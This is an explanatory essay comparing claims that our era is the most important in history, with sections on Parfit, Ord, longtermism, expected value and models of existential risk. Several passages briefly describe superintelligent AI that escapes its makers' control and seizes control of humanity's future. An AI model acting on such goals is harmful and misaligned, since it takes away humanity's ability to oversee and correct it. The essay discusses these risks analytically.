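# Hinge of history, the Precipice, the most important century and the most influential people: four claims about our time compared

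## What it can mean to call a time the most important

Several philosophers and writers have said that we live at an exceptional moment in human history, or have asked whether we do. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher who died in 2017, wrote that we live during the hinge of history. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, used his title as the name for the period since the first atomic bomb, in which humanity has had the power to destroy itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a series of essays in 2021 on why ours could be the most important century. William MacAskill, like Ord a philosopher at Oxford, restated the idea as a claim about people instead of periods, namely that we are among the most influential people who will ever live.

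The four claims can sound like one, and people who discuss them often treat them that way. For example, *Hinge of history*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, lists Parfit, Ord and Karnofsky as endorsing a single "hinge of history hypothesis". The forum is the main message board of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can.

MacAskill is hard to fit into that picture. He belongs to the same movement and strongly wants the world to do more to prevent human extinction. Yet in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020, published as a book chapter in 2022), he calls the claim he examines "quite unlikely to be true". These positions are consistent because that claim is much stronger than "the danger is real and we should act on it". He allows that the claim may be quite far from anything Parfit would have endorsed. Explaining why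 it is stronger requires some vocabulary.

### Longtermism, existential catastrophe and expected value

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future are a central part of what makes those actions right or wrong. Suppose a donor must choose between funding bed nets against malaria and funding research into stopping engineered pandemics. Most people would compare the lives each gift would save over the next few decades. A longtermist would also give a lot of weight to what everyone who might have lived afterwards would lose if a pandemic ended civilisation. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast this view with familiar appeals to plan for decades or perhaps a century, since the effects longtermists consider may lie thousands or even millions of years away. MacAskill's post *'Longtermism'* (2019) distinguishes longtermism,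 on which improving the long-run future is one key moral priority, from strong longtermism, on which it is the key priority.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces this use of "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Extinction is the clearest example. Ord adds a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. Because the loss must be permanent, a plague that killed half of humanity and set the survivors back five hundred years would not qualify, though it might be the worst thing that had ever happened. Ord deliberately leaves such new dark ages out of his subject. A bleak world dictatorship that could never fall would qualify even if it killed comparatively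 few people.

The concept of existential catastrophe has unclear boundaries. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down, so only premature extinction can count. It also wouldn't be a loss in itself if our descendants evolved into some other species. People also disagree about whether premature extinction would be enormously bad. The claim that it would be follows naturally if the value of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but much less clearly on "person-affecting" views, which (roughly) count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who doubt that extinction would be so bad may still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about how much is at stake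 in our century.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, which makes carrying the umbrella the better choice.

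Applied to the long-run future, the same sum gives startling results, because the values are so large. MacAskill reckons that if a billion people per century lived on Earth for the billion years or so that it stays habitable, 10,000 trillion people would be still to come. A precaution that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. (This assumes that humanity, once past the present danger, really does get its billion years.)

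Longtermists have a practical reason to ask whether our time is special. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of MacAskill's paper, longtermist altruists care how much impact they have, but not when it occurs. This makes waiting attractive, because money invested at 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund also becomes seven times as large a share of that economy. MacAskill counts recruiting like-minded people as a form of investment too. A delay of two centuries loses almost nothing if the future lasts a billion years. So there is a presumption in favour of investing and letting later people spend the money. The obvious way to overturn it is to show that our opportunities are far better than any our successors will have.

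Longtermism alone cannot show that our time is the most influential. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version of his argument, MacAskill (2019) found it striking how often people hold both views. He had the impression that many longtermists he knew would give the second more than a 30 per cent chance of being true. But the two views are separate. A longtermist may think the great opportunities lie a thousand years off. Someone with no interest in the distant future may think extinction is so likely this century that preventing it deserves priority for the sake of people already alive.

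### A time of perils and value lock-in

MacAskill knows of two views of history that might lead someone to call our time the most important. Both rest on an impartial judgment of events and on the idea that most of what matters lies in the far future.

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined a sequence that many planets might go through. Intelligent creatures evolve, discover science, and quickly gain unprecedented power to save and take lives. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do and come through safely, while others perish. A time of perils is a limited period of unusually high existential risk, after which the risk falls to a low level and stays there. In MacAskill's account, ours began with nuclear weapons and will soon include engineered pathogens that could kill everyone. It ends within a few centuries, either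 because people have become wise enough to handle their technology or because they have spread to several planets, making civilisation less fragile.

The value of reducing extinction risk now depends on how much risk comes later. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in every century. Humanity would then survive nine more centuries on average, and its chance of lasting a hundred would be about one in 38,000. Removing all of this century's risk would add one century to the expected total. Now suppose the 10 per cent risk lasts only two centuries and then drops to one in a million per century. The expected total becomes about 810,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds about 90,000. This century's risk is the same in both cases, but removing it is worth far more in the second. Someone who expects risk to stay high therefore has less reason to treat reducing it now as momentous than someone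 who expects it to fall.

MacAskill adds two further conditions. First, the risk must not be even higher in some later century, because that century may matter more than ours. Second, people must be able to do something about the risk. Otherwise, knowing that we live in a time of perils doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Ord argues that a very high level of risk cannot last long, because humanity will either bring it down or destroy itself within a small number of centuries. He thinks we are likely to survive.

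Value lock-in is a state in which whoever holds power can keep their values in force for an extremely long time. On this view, the turning point is the arrival of a technology that makes lock-in possible. MacAskill connects the view above all with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who both take that technology to be artificial intelligence that surpasses our own. Their scenario is roughly that, in the coming decades or centuries, someone builds an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and over perhaps days or weeks it becomes more intelligent than the rest of humanity combined. It can then determine what happens to our species and to the resources of the accessible universe. Everything afterwards depends on the AI's goals if its makers cannot control it, or on human preferences if they can and have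 aligned it with human values.

On this view, a graph of importance over time would be nearly flat, with one spike a few decades or a century wide, located roughly now. MacAskill calls that an astonishing claim. He grants that people before the spike could still matter a great deal, by preventing an earlier extinction or by shaping the values of the people alive during it. The time of perils need not have so sharp a peak.

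MacAskill's later book, *What We Owe the Future*, has a more general version of the idea, which he calls "early plasticity, later rigidity", meaning that values are easy to shape at first and then become hard to change. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls the pattern itself contentious, along with the premises that society is relatively plastic at present and that people can shape the values of the future at all. The post also objects that nobody has given the people who want to shape these values any authority to legislate for humanity, an objection that doesn't depend on whether the history is right.

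Perils and lock-in overlap, since a dystopia that can never end is both an existential catastrophe and a lock-in. Ord even describes every existential catastrophe, including extinction, as getting stuck in a bad set of futures. But a civilisation could come through a century of engineered plagues without anyone gaining the power to lock in its values, and a lock-in could happen peacefully and turn out well. People concerned about plagues will mostly want humanity to survive, while those concerned about lock-in will also care whose values prevail, and may regard the wrong values as no better than extinction.

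### Five questions to put to any such claim

Neither picture yet amounts to a definite claim. "Important" and "critical" are vague words, as MacAskill says, and he chooses one way among several of making them precise. Football shows how much room for choice there is. A supporter announces that Saturday's game is the most important match of the season. Before agreeing or disagreeing, a friend would do well to ask:

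1. How long is the period?
2. Compared with what?
3. Important in what respect?
4. How probable is it?
5. On what condition?

Claims about the most important time can differ in how long a period they cover. The supporter may mean Saturday's match alone, or she may mean the last five matches, of which Saturday's is the first. If all she knows is that one of those five will decide the title, there is only a one-in-five chance that it is Saturday's. A claim about a longer period is more likely to be right, but it is less useful to a coach deciding what to do this week. Longer periods also tend to be more important simply because they contain more. Five matches carry more points than one, and a millennium holds more events than a century, so a fair comparison needs periods of equal length.

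A claim that something is the most important can compare it with a few things or with thousands. Saturday's match is one of 38 in the season, but the club may have played five thousand in its history, and with luck it will play thousands more. We can use the club's records to argue about whether Saturday's match is the biggest so far, but whether it is the biggest the club will ever play also depends on matches that nobody has seen. Similarly, "the most important century there will ever be" is a claim about future centuries as well as past ones, while "the most important century yet" is only about the centuries so far.

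The match could be important in at least four ways. It might be dangerous, because a defeat would send the club down to a lower division. It might be decisive, because the result settles something that no later match can undo; a game between two clubs already sure of promotion can decide the championship with no danger to either. It might bring more change than any other match, with a new manager and six new players, even if nothing is at stake. Or an extra day of training might do more good before this match than before any other.

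That last sense is the easiest to confuse with decisiveness, but an example shows the difference. Suppose winning the title match is worth ten times as much as winning an ordinary match. Because the title opponents are so strong, an extra day's training raises the chance of beating them by only one percentage point, compared with twenty points for an ordinary match. If an ordinary win is worth 1, the extra day is worth 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 before the title match and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 before the ordinary one. The coach should therefore spend the day preparing for the ordinary match, even though the title match is far more decisive.

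People who agree on a probability can still sound as if they disagree. Suppose two supporters each think there is a 20 per cent chance that Saturday's match will decide the title. One tells everyone to cancel their plans, while the other says the match probably won't decide it. Both can be sensible, because a modest chance of something large may have enough expected value to justify acting, even though it probably won't happen.

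People tend to leave out conditions when they repeat a claim. "If we win the semi-final, the final will be the biggest match we have ever played" can be certain even when the club has only a 30 per cent chance of winning the semi-final. Without the "if", the prediction that the club will play its biggest match ever in this year's final has at most a 30 per cent chance of coming true. Claims about humanity may depend on civilisation surviving, on its settling other planets, or on a certain technology arriving soon. Survival is a peculiar condition because it affects how many later centuries there are to compare with ours. There may be millions if humanity survives this century, but there will be none if it dies out.

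So the supporter might mean that one of the last five matches this season will probably decide whether the club stays up. Or she might mean that a day's work will count for more at Saturday's match than at any other the club will ever play. Her friend can accept the first claim and think the second very unlikely without disagreeing with her about football.

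## Parfit's hinge of history

Parfit made his claim in two books and a talk, and in both books he made it while discussing something else. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) opens the part on future generations by saying that the most important part of moral theory covers our effects on them, "since the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He then immediately asks what would have made it true that a particular person never existed.

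The sentence gives readers a reason to care about the puzzles that follow. In one of them, a fourteen-year-old girl has a child and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child. Waiting would therefore not have been better for the boy, yet it seems that she should have waited. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem. It also arises for large policies, because they change who meets whom and so who is born. A policy that ruins the distant future may not be worse for anyone who ever lives in it. Parfit thinks such a policy is still wrong but admits that he has not found the principle that explains why, which is a serious gap in moral theory if the next few centuries are the most important ones.

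Parfit comes closest to giving a reason for the claim a few pages later, when he remarks that science has given his generation great ability to affect future people and to predict those effects. He also argues that distance in time does not make a harm matter less. Economists who discount the future at 5 per cent a year must count one death next year as worse than a billion deaths in 500 years, which he finds indefensible. But this is a reason to care about all later centuries, not the next few in particular.

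### Why killing everyone would be so much worse

In the book's final section, Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He believes most people would say the opposite. If only deaths are counted, they are right, because the first war kills 99 people for every additional person killed in the second.

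His reason is the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If its whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up about 0.4 seconds (five thousand years out of a billion). That history could resume after a war that left survivors, but not after one that killed everyone.

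Parfit expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would mourn all the happiness that future people would have enjoyed. Others think the mere sum of happiness has little value, and care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would mourn the greatest achievements of those kinds, which were still to come. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, note that Parfit did not say at the time which group he belonged to, but argue that his later work gives more weight to something like the second group's goods. In their version of his example, the survivors inherit a ruined world, where people live on for millions of years but their lives are never more than barely worth living. On the theory they assemble from Parfit's late papers, no number of such lives makes up for losing the best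 things in life, so the greater loss is between peace and a war that leaves survivors. Parfit's ranking therefore depends on the survivors being able to rebuild something good.

Even if we grant that, the comparison shows only how bad extinction would be, not that our time is special. A war that killed everyone in the year 5000 would still deprive humanity of 99.9997 per cent of the billion years. Parfit can single out the next few centuries only if extinction is more likely in them than later. In the book, he says that we could now destroy mankind, which explains why the danger began, but he doesn't explain why it should end.

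### The later statements

Parfit (2011) gives the claim its name in *On what matters*. Most of the book defends the belief that some things matter regardless of what anyone wants, and Parfit says little about which things matter until the last pages of the second volume. There he writes, "We live during the hinge of history". He argues that two centuries of discoveries in science and technology have made the world change faster than ever before, and that people will soon be far better able to change their surroundings, themselves and their successors. In his view, if people act wisely for the next few centuries, humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period", and their descendants could then settle the rest of the galaxy if necessary. A few pages later he concludes that what matters most now is that we avoid ending human history.

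In 1984 Parfit had said only "most important". Now he explains in what way, gives some reasons, and suggests how the danger might pass. His practical conclusion also depends on the future being worth having. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes Parfit's discussion of whether it would be, at the end of the book, as brief and inconclusive. Parfit leans towards yes, but says only that our descendants might make the future very good.

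Parfit gave the talk in 2015 at the Oxford Union for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. According to the EA Forum transcript, he said that we are living in the most critical part of human history. He also thought it fairly likely that we are the only intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, he said, this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe, because only we could give rise to a civilisation that filled the galaxy, lasted for billions of years and gave people much better lives than most have now, and we could "blow it".

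Parfit extends his claim from human history to the history of the universe. If there are other intelligent beings, they might fill the galaxy with good lives after we had gone. If there are none, any such future depends on us, so the most critical part of our history is also the most critical part of the universe's. The argument also requires that intelligence be unlikely to evolve elsewhere later, which the absence of other intelligent beings today doesn't establish. Being alone makes our survival matter far more, but it doesn't make the next few centuries any more dangerous than the ones after them.

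Parfit (2017) returned to the subject again in the third volume of *On What Matters*, published three weeks after he died. He writes that what now matters most is how we respond to various risks to humanity's survival, some of which we are creating ourselves. He regretted having said so little about what matters in a book with that title, and hoped to say more in a fourth volume. Beard and Kaczmarek found no surviving draft of it.

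### Putting the argument together

MacAskill remarks that Parfit, in his written work, "simply asserts" the claim and considers no arguments for or against it, but that work does contain the parts of an argument. Technology is changing the world faster than ever, and will soon give people far greater power over nature and over what kind of beings come after them. They could use that power to end human history or to shape all the rest of it. If history continues, it may last for billions of years and be much better than anything so far. Once people have spread through space, no single disaster can end human history. So the dangerous and decisive period runs from when people gain this power until they spread through space. Parfit expects this period to last a few centuries.

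Fast change supports less of Parfit's claim than it may seem to. Saying that the world has never changed as fast only compares the present with the past, and change might be even faster and more dangerous in the year 3000. MacAskill argues that growth cannot continue at anything like the present rate for ten thousand years. This helps Parfit, but it still leaves room for fast growth to last well beyond the next few centuries.

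The power to transform our successors is a different kind of reason, because it could be decisive without being dangerous. If parents learned to choose their children's temperaments, and chose children who would want to make the same choice for their own, the character of humanity might be settled for good, and peacefully. Parfit doesn't say whether he expects such changes to last. If later generations could easily undo them, they would not be decisive.

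In The Kathmandu Post's *The hinge of history* (2021), the philosopher Peter Singer reads Parfit as thinking of technologies that endanger us but, if we use them wisely, would also let our species survive the period and our descendants spread through the galaxy.

### Would spreading through space end the danger?

MacAskill finds Parfit giving only one argument, which comes from the talk. Parfit said that human history might end soon in many ways, though probably not through nuclear war, which had been his example in 1984. The simplest way is a really large asteroid. To guard against many of these dangers, he said, we need to put a few people on other planets and then go further. In his view, this is the most dangerous period because things will be less critical once we have spread out.

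How much settling other planets reduces the risk of extinction depends on the dangers a civilisation faces. Suppose a civilisation on one planet has a 10 per cent chance of being wiped out each century, with 1 per cent from local disasters, which strike a single planet, and 9 per cent from disasters that reach people wherever they live. It then settles two more planets. If local disasters strike each planet independently, the chance that they destroy all three in the same century is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But the total risk falls only from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent.

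MacAskill replies that most of the real dangers would reach people everywhere. He puts the risk of an asteroid collision, if nobody tried to prevent it, at about one in a million a century. Astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and there are several ways to deflect one. A collision probably wouldn't kill everyone anyway. Many mammals survived the impact that killed off the dinosaurs, and humans are far more numerous than any large wild animal has ever been, live in all sorts of environments, and have the technology to survive a long cold spell. If civilisation did collapse, MacAskill thinks the survivors would very probably rebuild it. They would have fuel, since a single American mine holds more recoverable coal than the world used between 1770 and 1830.

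Ord, by contrast, estimates the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and attributes nearly two-thirds of that to superintelligent AI with goals that conflict with ours. MacAskill points out that killing everyone in two planetary systems would be only slightly harder for such an AI than killing everyone in one. He says much the same of permanent totalitarian rule, sufficiently powerful doomsday cults, and a whole civilisation agreeing on the wrong moral view.

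If Ord's figures are right, this reply succeeds, but Parfit's argument faces a further difficulty that doesn't depend on those figures. It needs dangers that technology has recently created and that people could escape by living far apart. Asteroids can't be what makes our period more dangerous than earlier ones, because one is no more likely to hit the Earth in the next few centuries than in any few centuries of the Stone Age, when people also lived on only one planet. A hostile superintelligence would be new, but moving to Mars would do little to stop it. Engineered plagues may be the best candidate, because a germ has to travel with somebody or something, and a distant settlement might stop arrivals in time.

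MacAskill also doubts Parfit's timetable. The rapid growth of the past 250 years is a historical anomaly and could slow, so people may remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. If only settling space can end the danger, the danger would last far longer than Parfit's few centuries.

Living on one planet may do more to make our time decisive than to make it dangerous. MacAskill points out that civilisation is tiny today compared with one spread among the stars, so a given amount of money or effort is an unusually large share of the whole. Almost anyone can also talk to almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest star system and 100,000 to cross the galaxy. He considers this an important argument that our time is unusual, though it would apply equally to every century before people leave Earth.

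Parfit's claim could still be true even if the argument from space fails. In 2011 he wrote that our descendants could go elsewhere "if necessary", and he made survival depend on acting wisely. People might permanently reduce the risk while still living on Earth. But the claim would then require them to become wise within a few centuries and stay wise, and Parfit gives no reason to expect that.

### The hope for moral progress

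Parfit had high hopes for what people might learn about ethics. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, he observes that until recently hardly anyone had made non-religious ethics their life's work, and that many people have studied it systematically only since about 1960. He considered non-religious ethics the youngest and least advanced of the sciences, and so thought it might have the most progress still to make.

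MacAskill shares the hope but thinks it is in tension with the hinge claim. If later generations discover that we were badly wrong about science and morality, they will know better than we do how to use money and effort. We may even be doing harm with our best-intended projects. This seems to be a reason to think the people best placed to do good have not been born yet.

The conflict is real for MacAskill's version of the claim, which is bolder than Parfit's and concerns how much good people can do. It is much weaker for Parfit's own. A century can be the most dangerous in history even if its inhabitants understand ethics poorly, and their poor understanding may be part of the danger. In Parfit's book the hope even raises the stakes, since extinction would be so bad partly because of the achievements it would prevent. The hope does raise a problem about the power to transform our successors.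 If ethics is at such an early stage, this is a poor time to make permanent decisions, and acting wisely might mostly mean leaving them open.

### How much Parfit claimed

The period in Parfit's books is "the next few centuries", with no end date. He compares it with the whole of human history, and must mean to include the future. MacAskill observes that calling these centuries unusually important only among those of the next thousand years would not be a very strong claim. In the talk, Parfit widens the comparison to the history of the universe. The period stands out because it is both dangerous and decisive, and neither would be enough alone.

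Parfit attaches no probability to these claims. In the books he states the hinge claim flatly, while in the talk he qualifies the claim about human history with "I think" and the claim about the universe with "may". The claim about the universe is conditional on our being alone in it. The claim about human history would hold even if humanity died out in 2250, because these would still have been its most dangerous and decisive centuries. As far as MacAskill knows, Parfit never said how likely we are to survive them.

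Parfit didn't say that any particular person living now has unusual influence, or that an extra pound or hour of work does more good today than it would later. He didn't single out the twenty-first century either, so his claim would still be true if the decisive events all happened after 2100.

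## Ord's Precipice

Seventeen years before Parfit wrote of a hinge, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) described a period much like it in *Pale Blue Dot*. He takes "now" to mean the few centuries centred on the year in which somebody reads the book. He considers these centuries special because, for the first time, a species on Earth can wipe itself out and can travel to other planets. The same technology made both possible. A visitor who landed at a random moment in the planet's 4.5 billion years would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of arriving during these centuries.

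Sagan's evidence for the danger is largely that people have taken decades to understand the full dangers of technologies they invented. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered that these gases attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, but scientists did not understand the global effects of a nuclear war until 1983. He thinks we have probably yet to discover other dangers of our own making, some perhaps worse.

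Sagan thought that to survive, a civilisation must limit what anyone may do and also settle other worlds, because in the long run asteroids or comets will endanger everyone who stays at home. Later in the book he adds a third requirement, that people grow wiser as they grow more powerful. He was partly answering the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had estimated how long humanity would last using only its age so far. Sagan thought our prospects were worse than Gott's estimate in the short term but better in the long term, if we survive.

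### When the Precipice began

Ord opens his first chapter with Sagan's passage and calls the same period the Precipice. It began with the first atomic bomb, when, in his view, humanity's threat to itself first exceeded the threats from the natural world. *How to avoid extinction*, Raines's (2020) review of Ord's book, dates the start to 16 July 1945, when American scientists tested the bomb in the New Mexico desert.

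The date is partly symbolic, since the few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have killed everyone. But the test itself worried some of the scientists. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions a fear that the heat of the explosion might ignite the hydrogen in water and burn off the oceans. The scientists thought this unlikely, but many feared that their calculations had missed something.

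Ord estimates the natural risk of human extinction from our track record, so that he can compare it with human-made risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1 per cent in each century, our chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. So the natural risk must be far below 1 per cent a century, provided it hasn't been rising. Ord puts it at about 1 in 10,000.

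The same method doesn't work for dangers that are less than a century old. For the twentieth century, Ord guesses that the risk of extinction or an unrecoverable collapse was about 1 in 100. The most dangerous moment may have been the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A Soviet submarine captain, out of radio contact and under American depth charges, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough to fire it on any of the three other submarines nearby. But this one also carried the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would lead to a nuclear war with the Soviets at between 10 and 50 per cent. He warns against treating this as the chance that humanity would have ended, because it is far from certain that such a war would have ended civilisation for good.

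### One in six

Ord's total of 1 in 6, published in 2020, covers the next hundred years. The largest part, 1 in 10, comes from AI whose goals conflict with ours. He gives about 1 in 30 each to engineered pandemics and to human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen. People a century ago would have found it very hard to predict the risks he now considers greatest. He gives nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, which is ten times his figure for all natural dangers together.

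Ord explained his figure for AI to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two guesses. He gave a 50 per cent chance that somebody would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10 per cent. Somebody who is certain that such AI will arrive, but keeps the second guess, would put the risk from AI alone at 1 in 5 and the total risk at more than 1 in 4.

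Ord concentrates on an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions people gradually handing over more and more power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he leaves open whether his 1 in 10 figure includes these last two scenarios.

All of these numbers are judgements. Ord writes that they cannot be precise and are open to revision, but he gives them because the phrase "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent. They also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk. He compares our course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects us to remove one before anyone pulls the trigger.

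Ord's one in six is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, a collapse without recovery and a permanent dystopia. The headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) mistakes it for the chance of extinction alone, though the article's opening paragraph uses the right term, "existential catastrophe". In the interview, Ord imagines a society in which a few people live well, oppress everyone else, and use advanced surveillance and lie detection to keep things that way for good. An AI that took control for ever and left people alive would also count. Ord does not count a civilisation that stays free to change course but makes poor use of its future for millions of years. He calls that a failure to achieve our potential, because there is no moment at which the potential is lost.

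In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord went through the main risks again and thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Because of what people had done, emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. The narrower range came from better evidence, not from a change in how the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

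Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the foundation that supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He also said there is no known way for a war with present arsenals to cause human extinction, but he expected the arsenals to grow.

Ord found the changes in pandemic and AI risk mixed. Covid exposed weak defences, yet scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. In AI, language models had replaced game-playing systems as the most advanced systems. They learn much about human values from their training text and are not inherently agents, though he expected people to turn them into agents, as developers since have. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the world's largest companies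 were now racing one another. Ord gave no new risk estimates. He had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed by that much.

### Risk now and risk later

Ord claims that risk is high now and that it can later become low and stay low. His argument that such a high risk must end within a few centuries doesn't support the second claim, because extinction would end it too. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years and about a 1 in 80 million chance of lasting ten thousand. Whether the period is short also depends on how high the risk is. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if the risk were only 1 per cent, the period might go on for a very long time.

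Ord calls the safe state existential security. To reach it, people must first deal with the dangers they already face, then establish norms, institutions and treaties that keep the risk low for good. Humanity would then begin what he calls the long reflection, taking as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. He thinks later generations can do most of that work, but only people alive during the Precipice can secure the future.

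The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much depends on the later risk. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model that Ord uses too. Suppose that every century of human existence is worth v, that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

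v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 1/6, the future is worth 5v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 1/6 to 0.15, raises people's chance of surviving the century by 1/60. If they survive, they get this century and, on average, five more, so the gain is 1/60 × 6v = 0.1v.

The gain would be the same at any level of risk. If the risk were 1 per cent, cutting it by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by 1 in 1,000. Survivors could expect 100 centuries, counting this one, so the gain would again be 0.1v. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f times v. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the future that survivors can expect is shorter by the same factor.

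Ord accepts this result. He told Wiblin and colleagues that, on this model, reducing the risk is important but not overwhelmingly so. He added that his allies may be wrong to argue that people should work on the risk because it is high. A tenth of the value of a century would still be an enormous gain, but few projects could cut the risk by a tenth. Thorstad considers an action that lowers the risk by one trillionth, and notes that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

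Thorstad then changes the model in ways that might raise the gain. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, then with r at 1/6 his formula gives 0.6v for the 10 per cent cut. If the value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 6.6v. If people could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in every century, it would be about 0.67v. All three gains are far below the astronomical values that many longtermists attach to reducing the risk.

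As with the two-century danger described earlier, a fall in the risk makes a much larger difference. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 1 in 10,000, Ord's figure for natural risk, in every later one. People who survive this century can expect 10,000 centuries, counting this one. The 10 per cent cut still raises their chance of survival by 1/60, but the gain is now 10,000v/60, or about 167v.

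That is nearly 1,700 times the gain when the risk stays at one in six. Today's level of risk matters much less. If this century's risk were only 1 per cent and later fell to the same 1 in 10,000, the gain would still be 10v. Ord is right that, if we expect the risk to fall, a more dangerous present makes the work more valuable, but most of the value comes from the long, safe future.

The fall must also come soon and go far enough. Thorstad's formula gives these gains for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk alone:

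| Centuries at a risk of 1 in 6, counting this one | Gain if the risk then falls to 1 in 10,000 | Gain if it then falls to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167v | 1.7v |
| 5 | 80v | 0.9v |
| 10 | 32v | 0.4v |
| 20 | 5v | 0.1v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad illustrates the effect of delay with two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The first will be safe after the weekend, and so should spend a great deal on surviving it. The second will be safe only after a year and will almost certainly die before then, whatever happens this weekend, so it makes more sense for that person to enjoy the time left.

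### Would the risk really fall?

The usual reason for thinking that the risk is high now also suggests that it will keep rising. New technology created the danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Ord agrees that if our power continues to outgrow our wisdom, we should expect the risk to be higher next century and higher still the century after.

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser. He treats it as a single agent, still young, which could acquire virtues such as prudence and patience even if individual people changed little. When Wiblin and colleagues interviewed him, Arden Koehler asked why anyone should expect this. Ord answered that there are strong moral arguments for protecting the future which few people have heard, and that moral opinion can change quickly, as it did when concern for animals and the environment became part of ordinary morality within a generation.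 Koehler found these examples worrying, since factory farming and climate change had both got worse despite that concern. Ord replied that Britain had almost stopped burning coal, but he granted that an argument can become part of ordinary morality without determining how people act.

Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord says in any detail how wisdom would produce such a large fall in risk. He takes unity as an example. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people that cares only about its own has a twentieth as much reason to protect humanity as a united world would have. Unity could therefore strengthen that reason at most about twentyfold, and Thorstad thinks risk has to fall by far more than that. His calculation seems to leave out the danger from rivalry between countries, including nuclear war, which unity would remove. But this helps Ord's case only if the world is likely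 to unite within a few centuries, and he gives little reason to expect that.

Thorstad thinks more highly of an economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk may rise for centuries before it falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the risk in this model, whereas Ord worries mainly about risks from technology. Safety work also needs new technology, which can itself be dangerous. For example, technology that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also direct one towards it.

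The model also assumes that societies spend their money in the best way. Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues a reason to doubt this. Britain has about 1 per cent of the world's people, so if it pays to reduce a global risk, its citizens get only about 1 per cent of the benefit, and most of the people who would benefit have not been born.

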